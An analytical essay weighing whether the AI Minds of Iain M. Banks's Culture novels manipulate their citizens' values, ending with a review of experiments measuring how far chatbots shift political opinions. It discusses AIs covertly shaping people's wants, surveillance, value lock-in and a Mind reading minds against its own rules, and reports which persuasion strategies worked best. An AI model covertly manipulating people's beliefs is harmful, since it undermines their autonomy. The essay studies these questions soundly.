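# Value shaping by benevolent AI: whether a society without political conflict is a utopia or a product of manipulation

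## The Culture and the charge that its citizens are manipulated

Value shaping is any process that changes what people want or care about, whether or not they know it is happening. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers all do it. Suppose that artificial minds far more capable than any human run a rich society, wish its members well, and shape their values over many generations until what they want no longer brings them into conflict. Such a society might be a utopia, or it might be the most thorough case of manipulation ever, and its members would be badly placed to tell.

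The standard example is the Culture, a space-faring civilisation of humans and AIs that the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote about from 1987 to 2012. Scholars disagree about what sort of society it is. The political scientist Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, reports labels that run from "liberal utopia" to "totalitarian". The example matters beyond literary criticism because people who build AI have adopted it. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has praised the novels as the best picture of life after human-level AI, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. This makes Boucher and McAvan uneasy because, in their reading, the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent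 systems to govern on everybody's behalf.

Preference engineering is deliberate value shaping meant to produce particular wants. Political conflict is disagreement over what a group should do together, in which people push for different outcomes. A shaped society is one where value shaping has continued until political conflict has disappeared. The Culture is peaceful at home, but its critics and defenders disagree about whether it is a shaped society and whether anyone engineered it.

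### Life under the Minds

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that Ken MacLeod posted to a newsgroup at Banks's request, gives the fullest description of the Culture outside the novels. Seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture about nine thousand years ago, and thirty trillion people now belong to it. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings about ten million kilometres in circumference that spin to provide gravity and daylight. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing. There is no money, people work only because they enjoy it, and they normally live for 350 to 400 years.

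The Minds are the superhuman AIs that run the ships and habitats. The Mind at the hub of an Orbital manages transport, factories, communications and the library, while a ship's Mind is roughly to the ship what a brain is to a body. Other AIs designed nearly all of them. Banks says the designers intend a Culture AI to want, from the start, to live, have experiences and understand things, and to enjoy its own thinking.

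Formally, the Culture's citizens decide by vote. Anyone may call a ballot on any issue at any time, and every human or machine with a reasonable claim to a stake in the result has one vote. A Hub or some other machine usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. The Culture also strictly follows the rule that the more a person wants power, the less they should get.

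It is less clear how much the votes decide. Passengers on a starship can usefully vote on only so much, though Banks jokes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Damnjanović remarks that *Excession* (1996), a novel in which a group of Minds handles a crisis largely among themselves, somewhat undermines the picture of government by referendum. In defending planned economies, Banks insists that the mass of citizens must take a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in setting the goals, and the Culture can be judged by the same standard. Its citizens can certainly take part, but Banks does not say enough to show that their part is decisive.

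The Culture has manners instead of laws, and the penalties for bad manners are social. People stop talking to offenders or inviting them to parties, and sarcastic anonymous articles about them appear on the network. Even murderers are offered treatment rather than sent to prison, and a machine called a "slap-drone" follows them for life to prevent them from killing again. Theft is rare because anyone can have almost anything.

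People may leave the Culture, but anyone who renounces it loses access to its technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, supervises the emigrant's entry into the new society so that they do not start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it keeps the option of interfering later. Contact also follows anyone who sets off in a private ship to become the god or emperor of a backward planet. Whole ships and habitats have left too, notably the Peace faction, which refused to join a war. These terms suit someone who merely dislikes the Culture, but they also make leaving a large sacrifice, so most people's decision to stay is only weak evidence that they approve of how the Culture made them.

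### Six possible means of shaping

Critics who suspect manipulation start from these same details. The literary critic Alan Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, described language, entertainment and hormones as resources that the Minds oversee. The blogger BorisTheBrave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, added the citizens' genes to this list. Banks had said more about some of these things in interviews. The longest was with Roberts (2014), who questioned him by email in 2010 for her doctorate on the Culture.

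| Means | What Banks states | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited genetic changes | Nearly everyone carries them. They bring better health, sharper senses, somewhat higher intelligence and control over pain. In some eras people chose alterations for their children. | BorisTheBrave: they probably also keep citizens' characters within a safe range. |
| Marain, the designed common language | It encourages people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and so is not culturally neutral, as he told Roberts. | Jacobs: it is a powerful training in "correct" ideology. |
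| Lifelong education | It reminds people regularly that others suffer and that their own ease needs upkeep. | Jacobs: it answers a need for struggle that comfort leaves unmet. |
| Drug glands | They release mood-altering compounds at their owner's command, without addiction. | Jacobs: the Minds oversee hormones too, and rage seldom becomes a habit. |
| Games | They divert megalomaniacs. Some are so absorbing that players forget the real world. | Jacobs: the Culture has a distraction for every troubled mind. |
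| Social exclusion | It is the normal way of enforcing manners. | Jacobs: "social death" is the death that counts, since people otherwise live as long as they like. |

Banks states that all six exist, but the language and the education are the only ones he explicitly says are meant to influence how people think. The games come close, since they deal with a dangerous desire, but they give it an outlet without changing it.

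The genetic case is the most serious because nobody can decline an inheritance, but here the critics have to guess. The alterations Banks lists concern immunity, healing, the senses, sexual pleasure, pain and intelligence, not temperament. Yet near the end of the essay he writes that the people of the Culture seem to show "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry". He also told Roberts that homo sapiens might have no hope of becoming like the Culture without finding and destroying the genes for xenophobia, if such genes exist. That remark is about real humans, but it shows that Banks thought the obstacle might be genetic, so it is not unreasonable to suspect that the Culture removed it long ago.

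Jacobs's claim about drug glands goes further than Banks's description supports. Only the owner can operate a gland, which makes it a poor way for anyone else to control the owner. Banks even suggests that the glands could prompt political change. If everyone chose to spend most of their time intoxicated, the Culture would know that something was wrong with reality and would, he hopes, improve it. He reasons in the same way about changing sex. If one sex has a better life, more and more people will join it, and pressure for equality will build. In both examples, society changes to suit what its citizens already want. Jacobs's remark about rage is stronger, because people who can be calmed at will rarely hold on to a grievance, whether they or someone else triggers the calm.

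### The argument that the Culture is a dystopia

BorisTheBrave describes his method as "oppositional reading", which means deliberately interpreting a novel against its obvious sense. He argues that most of the novels take the perspective of people who accept the Culture's ideology, so he believes no broad claim about the society unless evidence in the books directly confirms it. He also refuses to explain anything by the needs of the plot.

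BorisTheBrave begins with how alike the Culture's citizens are. Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is considered a misfit because he is competitive and takes little interest in other people, but he would be unremarkable on Earth and still shares almost all of the Culture's values. Sociopaths seem to be missing altogether, and when the Culture needs one, it recruits an outsider. There are subcultures and even cults, but all of them are tame. The citizens come from several species and, he writes, outnumber present-day humanity by five orders of magnitude, so they ought to vary more than we do.

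That figure is too high. Thirty trillion people is 5,000 times the six billion that Banks gives for Earth, and about 3,700 times today's population of roughly eight billion. Both ratios are under four orders of magnitude, while five would be a factor of 100,000. The error does little harm to the argument. If sociopaths were as common in the Culture as they are on Earth, there would still be thousands of them for every one here, and chance could not explain their absence. BorisTheBrave also named a ship that a reader could not trace, then replied that an AI had hallucinated it and deleted the line.

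A bigger problem for BorisTheBrave's argument is that the Culture may have sociopaths. In an essay, Banks writes that megalomaniacs "are not unknown" in the Culture, discusses what happens to murderers, and mentions that Contact employs a few of the Culture's own antisocial members. BorisTheBrave could answer that an author's essay is not evidence from the novels, but the novels don't show a representative sample of the population. Banks told io9 that he writes about sceptics and defectors to keep the novels from getting preachy, and that the vast majority of the Culture's business is "totally, boringly peaceful". Most ordinary citizens never appear, so readers can't tell from the novels how many sociopaths the Culture has. This skew also helps BorisTheBrave, though, because if even the malcontents in the novels hold most of the Culture's values, the contented majority are presumably even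 more alike.

He infers from the likeness that the citizens are controlled. The Minds might do this through propaganda of superhuman subtlety, but he thinks genetic change is more likely, since it would make it safe to raise a Culture citizen in another society. He compares the citizens to the drones, AIs of roughly human intelligence whose makers design their personalities and allow only an acceptable range of behaviour.

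BorisTheBrave's clearest evidence is the birth rate. By convention each citizen bears one child (anyone can, because anyone can change sex), which holds the population roughly steady. But with unlimited resources and artificial gestation, one determined person could create an army of clones and raise them in isolation to share the same beliefs. Nobody has overrun the Culture this way, so something must prevent it. He finds it just as strange that no citizen has become a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that it has a claim on all of them.

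The arithmetic of the birth rate supports his argument. A lineage that began with one person and doubled every century would outnumber all thirty trillion citizens in about 4,500 years, half the Culture's history. A custom that nearly everyone follows is therefore not enough, and somebody has to deal with the exceptions. But the arithmetic cannot show that anyone has altered people's wants. Banks describes an open mechanism that could handle the exceptions. Depriving a child of the opportunity for education counts as maltreatment, and people close to the child may then supervise its upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small-scale vote. This rule would apply to anyone breeding indoctrinated clones. Blocking an act is a use of power and may need justifying, but it does not change the desire to act.

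BorisTheBrave then argues that the Minds' goodwill cannot simply follow from their intelligence, because the novels contain other superintelligences that lack it. Some of the Culture's own Minds, the Eccentrics, do not fully share its values, and on rare occasions a Mind goes rogue and the Culture destroys it. He concludes that the established Minds keep order by strength and monitoring, and that any misfits behave because they would lose a fight. This amounts to value lock-in, in which the values of the Minds present at the founding persist because nothing can revise them any longer. He thinks lock-in explains several oddities, including the Culture's half-hearted interventions abroad and its refusal to Sublime, or leave the material universe, as civilisations at its level usually do.

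Banks explained that refusal differently to Roberts, saying that the Culture regards Subliming as selfish while there is still good to do in the physical universe. The slowness of change is better evidence for lock-in. Banks writes that the Culture reached a roughly steady state thousands of years ago and should remain in it for thousands of generations, and Damnjanović quotes an outsider in *Use of Weapons* (1990) who tells a Culture woman "your stasis is your society". Lock-in would produce this long stability, but so would people repeatedly reviewing their arrangements and finding them satisfactory.

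BorisTheBrave ends by likening the citizens to pets, because they get lavish treats and attention, have no real influence, and live in a "sugar bowl" without realising it. Even Special Circumstances, the espionage branch of Contact where many of the heroes work, is a sham in his view, because the Minds could build better agents than any human. Banks himself makes a similar comparison when he gives the humans and drones aboard starships a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though he is describing ships that can fly without them.

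Jacobs raised a related suspicion sixteen years earlier. He notes that the Minds keep tens of billions of people content at home but are often surprised by outsiders, as when their secret meddling among the Chelgrians led to a civil war. He infers that the Minds' power is largely "the power of control", and that it works on people who speak their language and use their drugs. He may be right, but the Minds also know their own citizens far better than they know strangers, and people who lack for nothing may be easier to predict.

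Jacobs also gives evidence against the idea that the Minds thoroughly engineer what citizens want. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people are so desperate for concert seats that they trade favours for them and in effect reinvent money, although anyone can have a perfect simulation. Gurgeh cheats at a game out of pride and pines for a woman who is not attracted to him. If the Minds had fitted citizens' desires to what was available, they would be unlikely to have left such desires in place.

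### What defenders answer

One commenter on BorisTheBrave's essay *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, on the forum LessWrong, denied that the missing vices called for any hidden control. The commenter argued that scarcity causes trauma, which warps people, and that without scarcity all but a slim minority will settle happily into pleasure and gossip, with very little propaganda necessary. If so, the vices were never part of human nature. Jacobs's examples of pride and longing suggest that abundance alone cannot account for all the missing vices, but the commenter's argument can still hold if abundance removes most of what makes people dangerous to one another.

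Another commenter accepted that the Culture shapes people and defended it. The commenter argued that a civilisation needs some fixed values, since one that let its members found a cult bent on exterminating everybody else might not last long. Even "live and let live" is a value, and many people reject it. This argument justifies a few firm rules against destroying others, but it doesn't justify preserving the whole outlook of the founding Minds. The same commenter regarded sociopathy as a disability that usually makes life worse for sociopaths and those around them, which would make removing it a benefit. The commenter would rather trust the Minds to make such decisions, just as someone playing chess against Garry Kasparov for their life would let a chess program choose the moves. The comparison is flawed because politics is partly an argument about what counts as winning, which everyone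 agrees on in chess.

The longest exchange in the LessWrong discussion was about death. Culture citizens could live more or less for ever, but almost all of them choose to die after 350 to 400 years, by Banks's figure (one commenter remembered it as 500). Some participants found this so strange that they thought the Minds must have engineered it. Others replied that no human being has ever lived that long, so nobody knows what weariness it brings, and that the Culture treats a mind as inviolable and so has to take people at their word. Banks's account gives some support to both sides. Immortality, long-term storage and transfer of one's personality into a machine are all available, and nothing is compulsory. But the Culture considers it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural, and bad manners are what it punishes. This may be the critics' best example, because nearly everyone turns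 down the alternatives even though they are free and refusing them means dying.

In Time's *Iain Banks: The Matter Interview*, Banks insisted that the Culture is a utopia and that he would live in it. He added that even fascists and "power junkies" can have what they want there, in virtual reality. He admitted to Roberts that his writing probably endorses the Culture's point of view too much, and told her that its people command their technology and do not feel controlled by it. He described a practical utopia as a society run for everyone's benefit that keeps suffering as low and well-being as high as its means allow. The Culture easily meets this standard, but a manipulated population could too, because the standard doesn't cover how people came to want what they want. Banks could write his Minds as kind, but that doesn't settle whether kindness entitles anyone to shape other people.

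### Three questions inside one charge

People in this debate often answer a different complaint from the one being made, because "dystopia" covers three. The commenter who would gladly see sociopathy edited out is addressing whether people's lives go well. The one who blames scarcity for human vice is denying that anyone tampered with the citizens. The chess comparison is about who should make the decisions. A person can consistently think that the Minds made their citizens happy by manipulating them, or that the Minds were honest with everyone but lacked the authority to act as they did.

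The first question is whether the society is good for its members. They are healthy, safe and free to do nearly anything they like, but some of their wants may be adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk or changed to fit what a person can get. If citizens care little about governing themselves only because the Minds already govern, satisfying their remaining wants might be a poor measure of how well their lives are going. BorisTheBrave has this in mind when he treats comfort as only a foundation for higher wants such as justice and self-determination.

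Whether the Culture's citizens were manipulated depends on how they came by their values, however pleasant the result. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. It threatens autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values. The six means of shaping values differ a good deal in how much they threaten it. An adult can argue with a teacher or find other friends when the old ones turn cold, but can't argue with an edited genome. It may also matter whether people have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed, and whether the shaping respected them. A citizen who asks for treatment has expressed a meta-preference, while a child whose ancestors chose its genes had no chance to do so.

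Whether the Minds have the right to shape anyone is a question of legitimacy. Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others, which is different from exercising it well, so good results do not automatically establish it. Domination, a related idea, means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if that power is never used, so a kind master can still dominate. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion recalled a Mind that reads people's thoughts without permission, in breach of the Minds' own rules. The other Minds disapprove and have given it an obscene nickname, but none of them stops it.

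## How political conflict can disappear

Political conflict depends on several conditions, which philosophers discuss as the circumstances of justice and the circumstances of politics. Conflict can end when a society loses any one of them, so the critics can't infer that somebody shaped the Culture's citizens just because it has little political conflict at home.

### What conflict needs

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice* that people would have no use for property rules if nature gave everyone more than they could ever want. Nobody would bother to call an object "mine", because anyone who lost it could pick up another just as good. He noted that people already treat air and water this way, as well as land in fertile countries with few inhabitants. Property rules also become useless in extreme scarcity, since survivors of a shipwreck will grab whatever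 keeps them afloat. He thought justice matters between these extremes, where people can produce plenty by working and where they care about others but care more about themselves and their friends.

John Rawls took up this idea in *A Theory of Justice*, and philosophers now call such conditions the circumstances of justice. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) gives a typical list: vulnerability, moderate scarcity, limited altruism, gaps in people's knowledge, and different ideas of what makes a life good. According to this argument, justice would be neither necessary nor possible without these conditions.

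Hume was mostly concerned with competing interests, but people also quarrel because they have different opinions about what is right. In Latham-Gambi's example, two people who both intend to take the last biscuit have conflicting interests, but they disagree only if each thinks they ought to have it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, the subject of Latham-Gambi's article, argued that politics has to take lasting disagreement for granted. In what he calls the "circumstances of politics", people feel the need for a common decision or course of action but disagree about what it should be.

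Political conflict requires both disagreement and a need to act together. Two neighbours can disagree all their lives about whether wilderness has value in itself, but they need a decision only when one of them wants to build on it. Most writers on Waldron have focused on the disagreement, but Latham-Gambi argues that the need to act together is more fundamental.

### Five routes to quiet

Abundance lowers the stakes of political conflict. Damnjanović retells an episode from *The State of the Art* (1991) in which a crew member visiting Earth becomes keen on the idea of payment, so his ship makes him a flawless diamond the size of his fist. He soon loses interest in it and has the ship put it into orbit around Neptune. But abundance helps only with things that can be copied. It can't settle who gets a particular valley or whether a civilisation goes to war.

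Banks doubted that abundance would be enough. Norman's doctoral thesis on the novels, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, quotes a 2008 interview in which Banks said that many people had been living in something very like a post-scarcity society for over a decade and "still collectively behaved like slavering morons". This counts against the view that wealth alone explains the Culture's lack of political conflict.

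Political conflict can also disappear because people separate and live as they like. Hume imagined the extreme case, a species whose members could each survive and reproduce alone and so would have no use for justice or conversation. The Culture can come closer to this than any country on Earth because living space is so plentiful. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area, and that the loose debris in an average star system is almost always enough for one. Restless citizens can also join Contact or Special Circumstances, which take them to places where there is still something to fight for. Damnjanović compares this to Francis Fukuyama's remark that it is probably healthy for liberal democracies to have a poorer world that absorbs the energies of such people.

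People may instead reach agreement through reasoning, changing their minds when they hear an argument they had not considered or learn that they had a fact wrong. Culture citizens debate their ballots mostly on the information network, where Banks says an individual can have the most personal influence.

In the fourth route, someone or something shapes people's wants until they no longer clash. Hume imagined the result. If everyone cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, he wrote, nobody would put up markers between fields. He thought families came close to this. He also noted that religious enthusiasts had often tried to share all their goods, but gave up when their selfishness returned or turned out to have been there all along. He asks the reader to suppose that somebody could "implant in the human breast perfect moderation and humanity", but doesn't consider who would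 do this.

Finally, people may keep their wants but lose the power or the courage to press them. Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought humans should treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice. He also thought the two groups could not form a society, because a society "supposes a degree of equality". He added that Europeans had been tempted to see "Indians" in this way and had then treated them without justice or even humanity.

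The Culture's humans are weak in this way compared with the Minds. Norman quotes Jernau Gurgeh's complaint in *The Player of Games* that "no one person can have a real effect anymore", and adds that the Minds can watch every inhabited area at all times. People who know they can be watched might keep their complaints to themselves. But Jacobs wrote in *The New Atlantis* that citizens can tell the Minds to stop monitoring their conversations, and that the Minds appear to comply, at least for a while.

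### Three residents and a park

An invented example shows how these routes differ. Three people share a habitat and have to decide how much of it should be parkland, one of the things Banks imagines passengers asking a ship for. One wants 10 per cent, one wants 50 and one wants 90. They vote and choose 50, because against any other figure, two of the three would prefer 50. The result is 40 points from what the first and third residents each want and exactly what the second wants, so the distances sum to 80, the lowest total any single figure can give.

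| What happens | What the three then want | What they get | Sum of distances | Gap between highest and lowest want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They vote in one habitat | 10, 50, 90 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Abundance cuts the stakes to a tenth | 10, 50, 90 | 50 | 8, weighted by the stakes | 80 |
| Each gets a separate habitat | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Argument brings them closer | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
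| Somebody shapes all three | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody takes away the vote | 10, 50, 90 | 50 | 80, but silenced | 80 |

Separation and shaping both bring the sum to 0. Separation gives the residents what they already wanted, whereas shaping changes what they want to match what they get. The sum would also be 0 if the shaper had taught all three to want 5 per cent parkland instead of 50 and they had then received it, although none of them originally wanted so little.

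Good arguments and shaping can also produce the same figures. In the example, argument leaves some variety, but it could have brought all three residents to 50, as shaping does. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to find out how the residents' minds changed.

If the residents lose the vote but whoever takes over keeps the parkland at 50, everyone is as close to what they want as before. Waldron would still object, because the residents have lost a form of respect. In a passage quoted in Eisgruber's *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), he says that giving equal weight to individual votes is "a way of respecting persons".

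A visitor looking only for protests would find none in the separate, shaped or silenced habitats, and perhaps a few complaints in the rich one. The absence of protest is therefore not enough to show how political conflict disappeared in a society.

### Four tests

An investigator who can do more than look for protests could ask whether people still differ from one another, and whether their views change when they live outside the society or when somebody tells them exactly how they came to hold those views. The investigator could also ask whether people secede when they have a real chance to. At least in simple cases, the answers will differ depending on how the conflict disappeared.

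| Route | Variety | Living outside | Disclosure | Secession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Survives | Quarrels return if goods are scarce | Little change | Rare |
| Separation | Survives between groups | Little change | Little change | Common |
| Agreement through reasons | Shrinks, mostly on questions where evidence helps | Changes only if people meet new reasons | Little change | Rare |
| Shaping | Disappears | Changes if the shaping needs upkeep | Changes if the shaping relied on secrecy | Rare |
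| Silence | Survives in private | People speak up | Little change | Common, if people dare |

Both arguments and value shaping can reduce the variety of people's views, so it helps to look at which questions people have stopped disagreeing about. Evidence can bring people to agree on whether a bridge is safe, but it is much less able to settle how much parkland is pleasant. If thirty trillion people agreed about parkland, there would be more reason to suspect shaping than if they agreed about bridges.

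Living outside the society is hard to use as a fair test of whether it shaped a citizen's views. A citizen who moves from the Culture to a poor planet leaves the Minds behind but also encounters scarcity, and either could change their views. They would also keep any inherited genetic changes, so their views could stay the same even if genetic shaping had produced them.

A better comparison might be available within the Culture. Banks says that some people there prefer to be "more human-basic" and lack the usual genetic alterations, and that not everyone speaks Marain, the designed language. If citizens without the alterations hold the same political views as everyone else, the alterations probably do not explain why citizens agree. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who avoid the alterations may be unusual in other ways too.

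Disclosure works because some beliefs depend on people not knowing where the beliefs came from. People still believe in multiplication when they remember that a teacher taught it to them, but they may think less of a restaurant after learning that the owner paid their friend to praise it. If people change their minds after disclosure, that is good evidence that the shaping relied on secrecy. But a thorough shaper could also prepare people to accept the disclosure, so if they don't change their minds, that is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

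The chance to secede has to be real. A group that can take its own ship or Orbital gives up much less by leaving than a lone emigrant, who loses the Culture's technology, so the group's choice to stay or leave is better evidence of what its members want.

### The war vote and the cable cars

The Culture's largest known dispute was over whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire that was conquering other species. Banks writes that ships and habitats voted independently just before the war. The majority chose to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. The two sides never completely reunited, because many in the Peace faction preferred to stay out while the majority would not renounce the future use of force. The faction still has millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems. Banks doesn't say how full these Orbitals are, but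 by his figures a hundred full ones would hold five trillion people, a sixth of the Culture's population.

The Culture does well on two of the tests in this dispute. Its people still held different views on one of the gravest questions a society can face, and those who lost the vote were able to secede and did, apparently with their habitats intact. The evidence on living outside is weaker. The Peace faction remained pacifist long after it left, but it took its Minds and its upbringing with it, so it never escaped most of the suspected means of shaping. Banks describes nothing like the disclosure test.

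A critic could reply that the dispute was really among the Minds. Machines vote as well as humans, and Banks reports the result by ship and habitat, so readers cannot tell whether the humans aboard decided for themselves or followed their Mind. A habitat whose humans had outvoted its Mind on the war would be much better evidence of independent human judgment. The disagreement was also fairly narrow. As Banks describes it, the two sides argued about whether to use force, and neither wanted to conquer anyone for gain.

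The cable-car quarrel in *Look to Windward* is trivial by comparison, but Norman describes it in more detail. Bregan Latrey, who lived on the Orbital Masaq', wanted to run cable cars across an area of wilderness. The Orbital's Hub, a Mind, refused to build them because the designers had intended the area to be wild. It told Latrey to build them himself and gave him the design time and manufacturing capacity he needed. He found volunteers and began putting up pylons. Opponents calling themselves the Preservationeers began to undo the work, and the Hub had to arbitrate.

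The residents held many votes, including some on who could vote. At first only people living near the pylons could take part, but later ballots were open to anyone on the Orbital. Latrey eventually won permission to finish his system on condition that he never build another elsewhere. The Hub's avatar, the body through which it talks to people, remarks that democracy in action "can be an unpretty sight".

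Abundance did not prevent this quarrel, because the Hub could supply any number of pylons but only one such wilderness. One group pulled down what another had built, so nobody had shaped the residents into agreement or frightened them into silence. Norman doesn't report that an argument changed anyone's mind. The votes settled the matter with a compromise that left cable cars in one place and kept Latrey's pylons out of the others. The Hub thought the project was a mistake but did not get its way, since the residents let Latrey finish it. The Hub itself tells the story, which is a reason for some caution.

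The two disputes rule out the simplest version of the charge, that the Minds have shaped every citizen to want the same things. A more careful critic could say that the Minds shape only the wants that matter to them and leave people to argue about scenery. If so, disputes should become rarer as the stakes for the Minds rise. The war vote is evidence against this, because the war put the Culture itself at risk. The theory fits better with Banks's essay, which describes no ballot on whether Minds should continue to run the habitats, although anyone may call one.

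### Explanations that need no manipulator

The Culture's citizens may be alike partly because of how their society began. According to Banks, its founders lived on ships and habitats that had broken away from states and commercial powers, so the first citizens were people willing to rebel together. Living in space, they depended on each other and on their machinery to survive. Banks argues that several generations of this would produce strong cohesion within a ship and loose relations between ships, whatever people's original politics. Those who couldn't bear the result could leave, which would have made the people who remained even more alike. In this account, circumstances shaped people's values without anyone having to plan it.

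The philosopher Joseph Heath developed the fullest account of this kind in *Why the Culture Wins*. He begins with a friend's claim that if people released dogs of any breed onto the streets of Thailand, within a couple of generations their descendants would all look like the same dog. Heath thinks the Culture is what remains after cultures have competed in the same way for a very long time.

Heath argues that for most of history, cultures spread because they supported institutions that made societies rich or strong. Roman culture supported a lasting empire, and Han culture spread through China along with its bureaucracy and examinations. Over the past century, almost every society has accepted the need for a market economy and a bureaucratic state, so cultures no longer differ much in how well they make a society work, but they still differ in how readily people adopt them. Heath borrows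 the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of a meme, a piece of culture, such as a chain letter, that spreads because people readily copy it, whether or not it benefits them.

In the Culture, technology has solved the remaining practical problems, including crime and scarcity. Heath concludes that the culture that wins under these conditions will be the one humanoids find most appealing. It also needs a way to spread, which Contact provides. When nobody has to work, everything people do becomes a hobby, and they begin to feel useless. Improving other civilisations through Contact gives them a purpose and turns those civilisations into new copies of the Culture.

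This account explains why citizens are so alike without supposing that anyone shaped them, just as the street dogs look alike though nobody bred them to. It also implies that outsiders with different upbringings should find the Culture attractive, and in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) they do. Horza, who fights for the Idirans, is tired of hearing people from less advanced societies talk enviously about how much fun the Culture is. If people the Minds never raised want the same life, the Minds did not need to engineer that desire in their own citizens.

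One reader of the essay shared BorisTheBrave's worry about birth rates and predicted that "the Amish take over". Another answered that this would happen only if the children kept their parents' values. A third objected to Heath's comparison of the Culture to the Borg, the beings in *Star Trek* who forcibly absorb everyone they meet. This reader argued that the comparison is not much use because every society tries to reproduce itself, so it fits all of them.

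Banks's own description of the Culture conflicts with part of Heath's account. Banks says that the Culture does not actively encourage immigration, because that would look like disguised colonialism, and that Contact tries to help other civilisations develop their own potential without turning them into miniature versions of the Culture. Heath would reply that the Culture's members sincerely believe this but are deceiving themselves. Heath also says that AIs make all the important decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the vote on the war.

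The theory is also incomplete, because competition for human tastes might explain the humans' values but not those of the Minds. Other AIs design the Minds to have certain wants, so at least half of the society has values that somebody chose. Heath also says that Contact deliberately and sometimes secretly steers other civilisations towards the Culture's values, so people in a newly converted society could fairly complain of manipulation even if the Culture's older citizens could not.

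### When no evidence would count

Defenders can point to the Peace faction, the cable cars and these rival explanations, but a determined critic can still say that the Minds are clever enough to have arranged it all, and that the lack of evidence for manipulation shows how subtle it is. A simple calculation shows what is wrong with this argument.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Minds manipulate their citizens, then searches for traces of manipulation and finds none. If manipulating Minds would leave a trace half the time and honest Minds never would, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If manipulating Minds are too subtle to ever leave a trace, the search would find nothing whether or not the Minds were manipulating anyone, so the chance stays at 20 per cent.

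Finding nothing suspicious could raise the probability that the Minds are manipulating people only if honest Minds were more likely than manipulative ones to leave something suspicious behind. That is possible, because a manipulator might hide innocent coincidences that an honest Mind would leave alone. But then finding something suspicious would have to count as evidence that the Minds are honest. If a critic treats both results as evidence of manipulation, no search could test the critic's theory.

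Such a theory could still be true, since a mind far more capable than ours might be able to change what people want without leaving a trace. But the same reasoning applies equally to an honest Mind, so it gives nobody a reason to suspect one society more than another. BorisTheBrave's suggestion of superhumanly subtle propaganda has this weakness. His suggestion of genetic control avoids it, because an investigator could compare citizens who have the alterations with those who lack them.

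A critic can also make the propaganda theory testable by saying in advance what manipulative Minds would never do. For example, the critic might say that they would never allow, and then obey, a vote that took an important power away from them against their advice. A single such vote would then refute the theory.

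## How far AI systems have been shown to change political views

Researchers have measured how much existing AI systems change people's political views. Their results help show how far these systems already have the power that the Culture's critics attribute to its Minds.

A single conversation with an AI can move people's opinions on an issue, such as whether to raise a tax, by around ten points on a 100-point scale, though most of that change fades within months. Hostility towards political opponents is separate from opinion, since people can disagree without disliking each other, and changing what people see on social media has altered it within days. Deep values, meaning the principles that guide someone's judgments across many situations, are harder to measure than opinions, and researchers have hardly tested whether AI can change them.

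### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults exchanged messages with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

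Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about nine points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model, as Hackenburg and colleagues report in the accepted version of the paper. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The findings may differ because a gain of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

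Both teams found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little. In the British experiments it added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. But the models were given only a person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A Mind that had known someone since birth would have far more information, so we can infer little from this result about what it could do.

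Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computation in a model's initial training would add 1.59 points to a baseline of 10.6. If that trend stayed linear, reaching 50 points would take about 25 tenfold increases. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the estimate is evidence against the idea that size alone will soon make a system irresistible.

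Later training mattered more than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent participants that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o. Persuasion on this scale therefore does not require an AI far more intelligent than people, or even a large company.

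The researchers also gave the models different strategies. The most effective was telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than that basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing personal experience.

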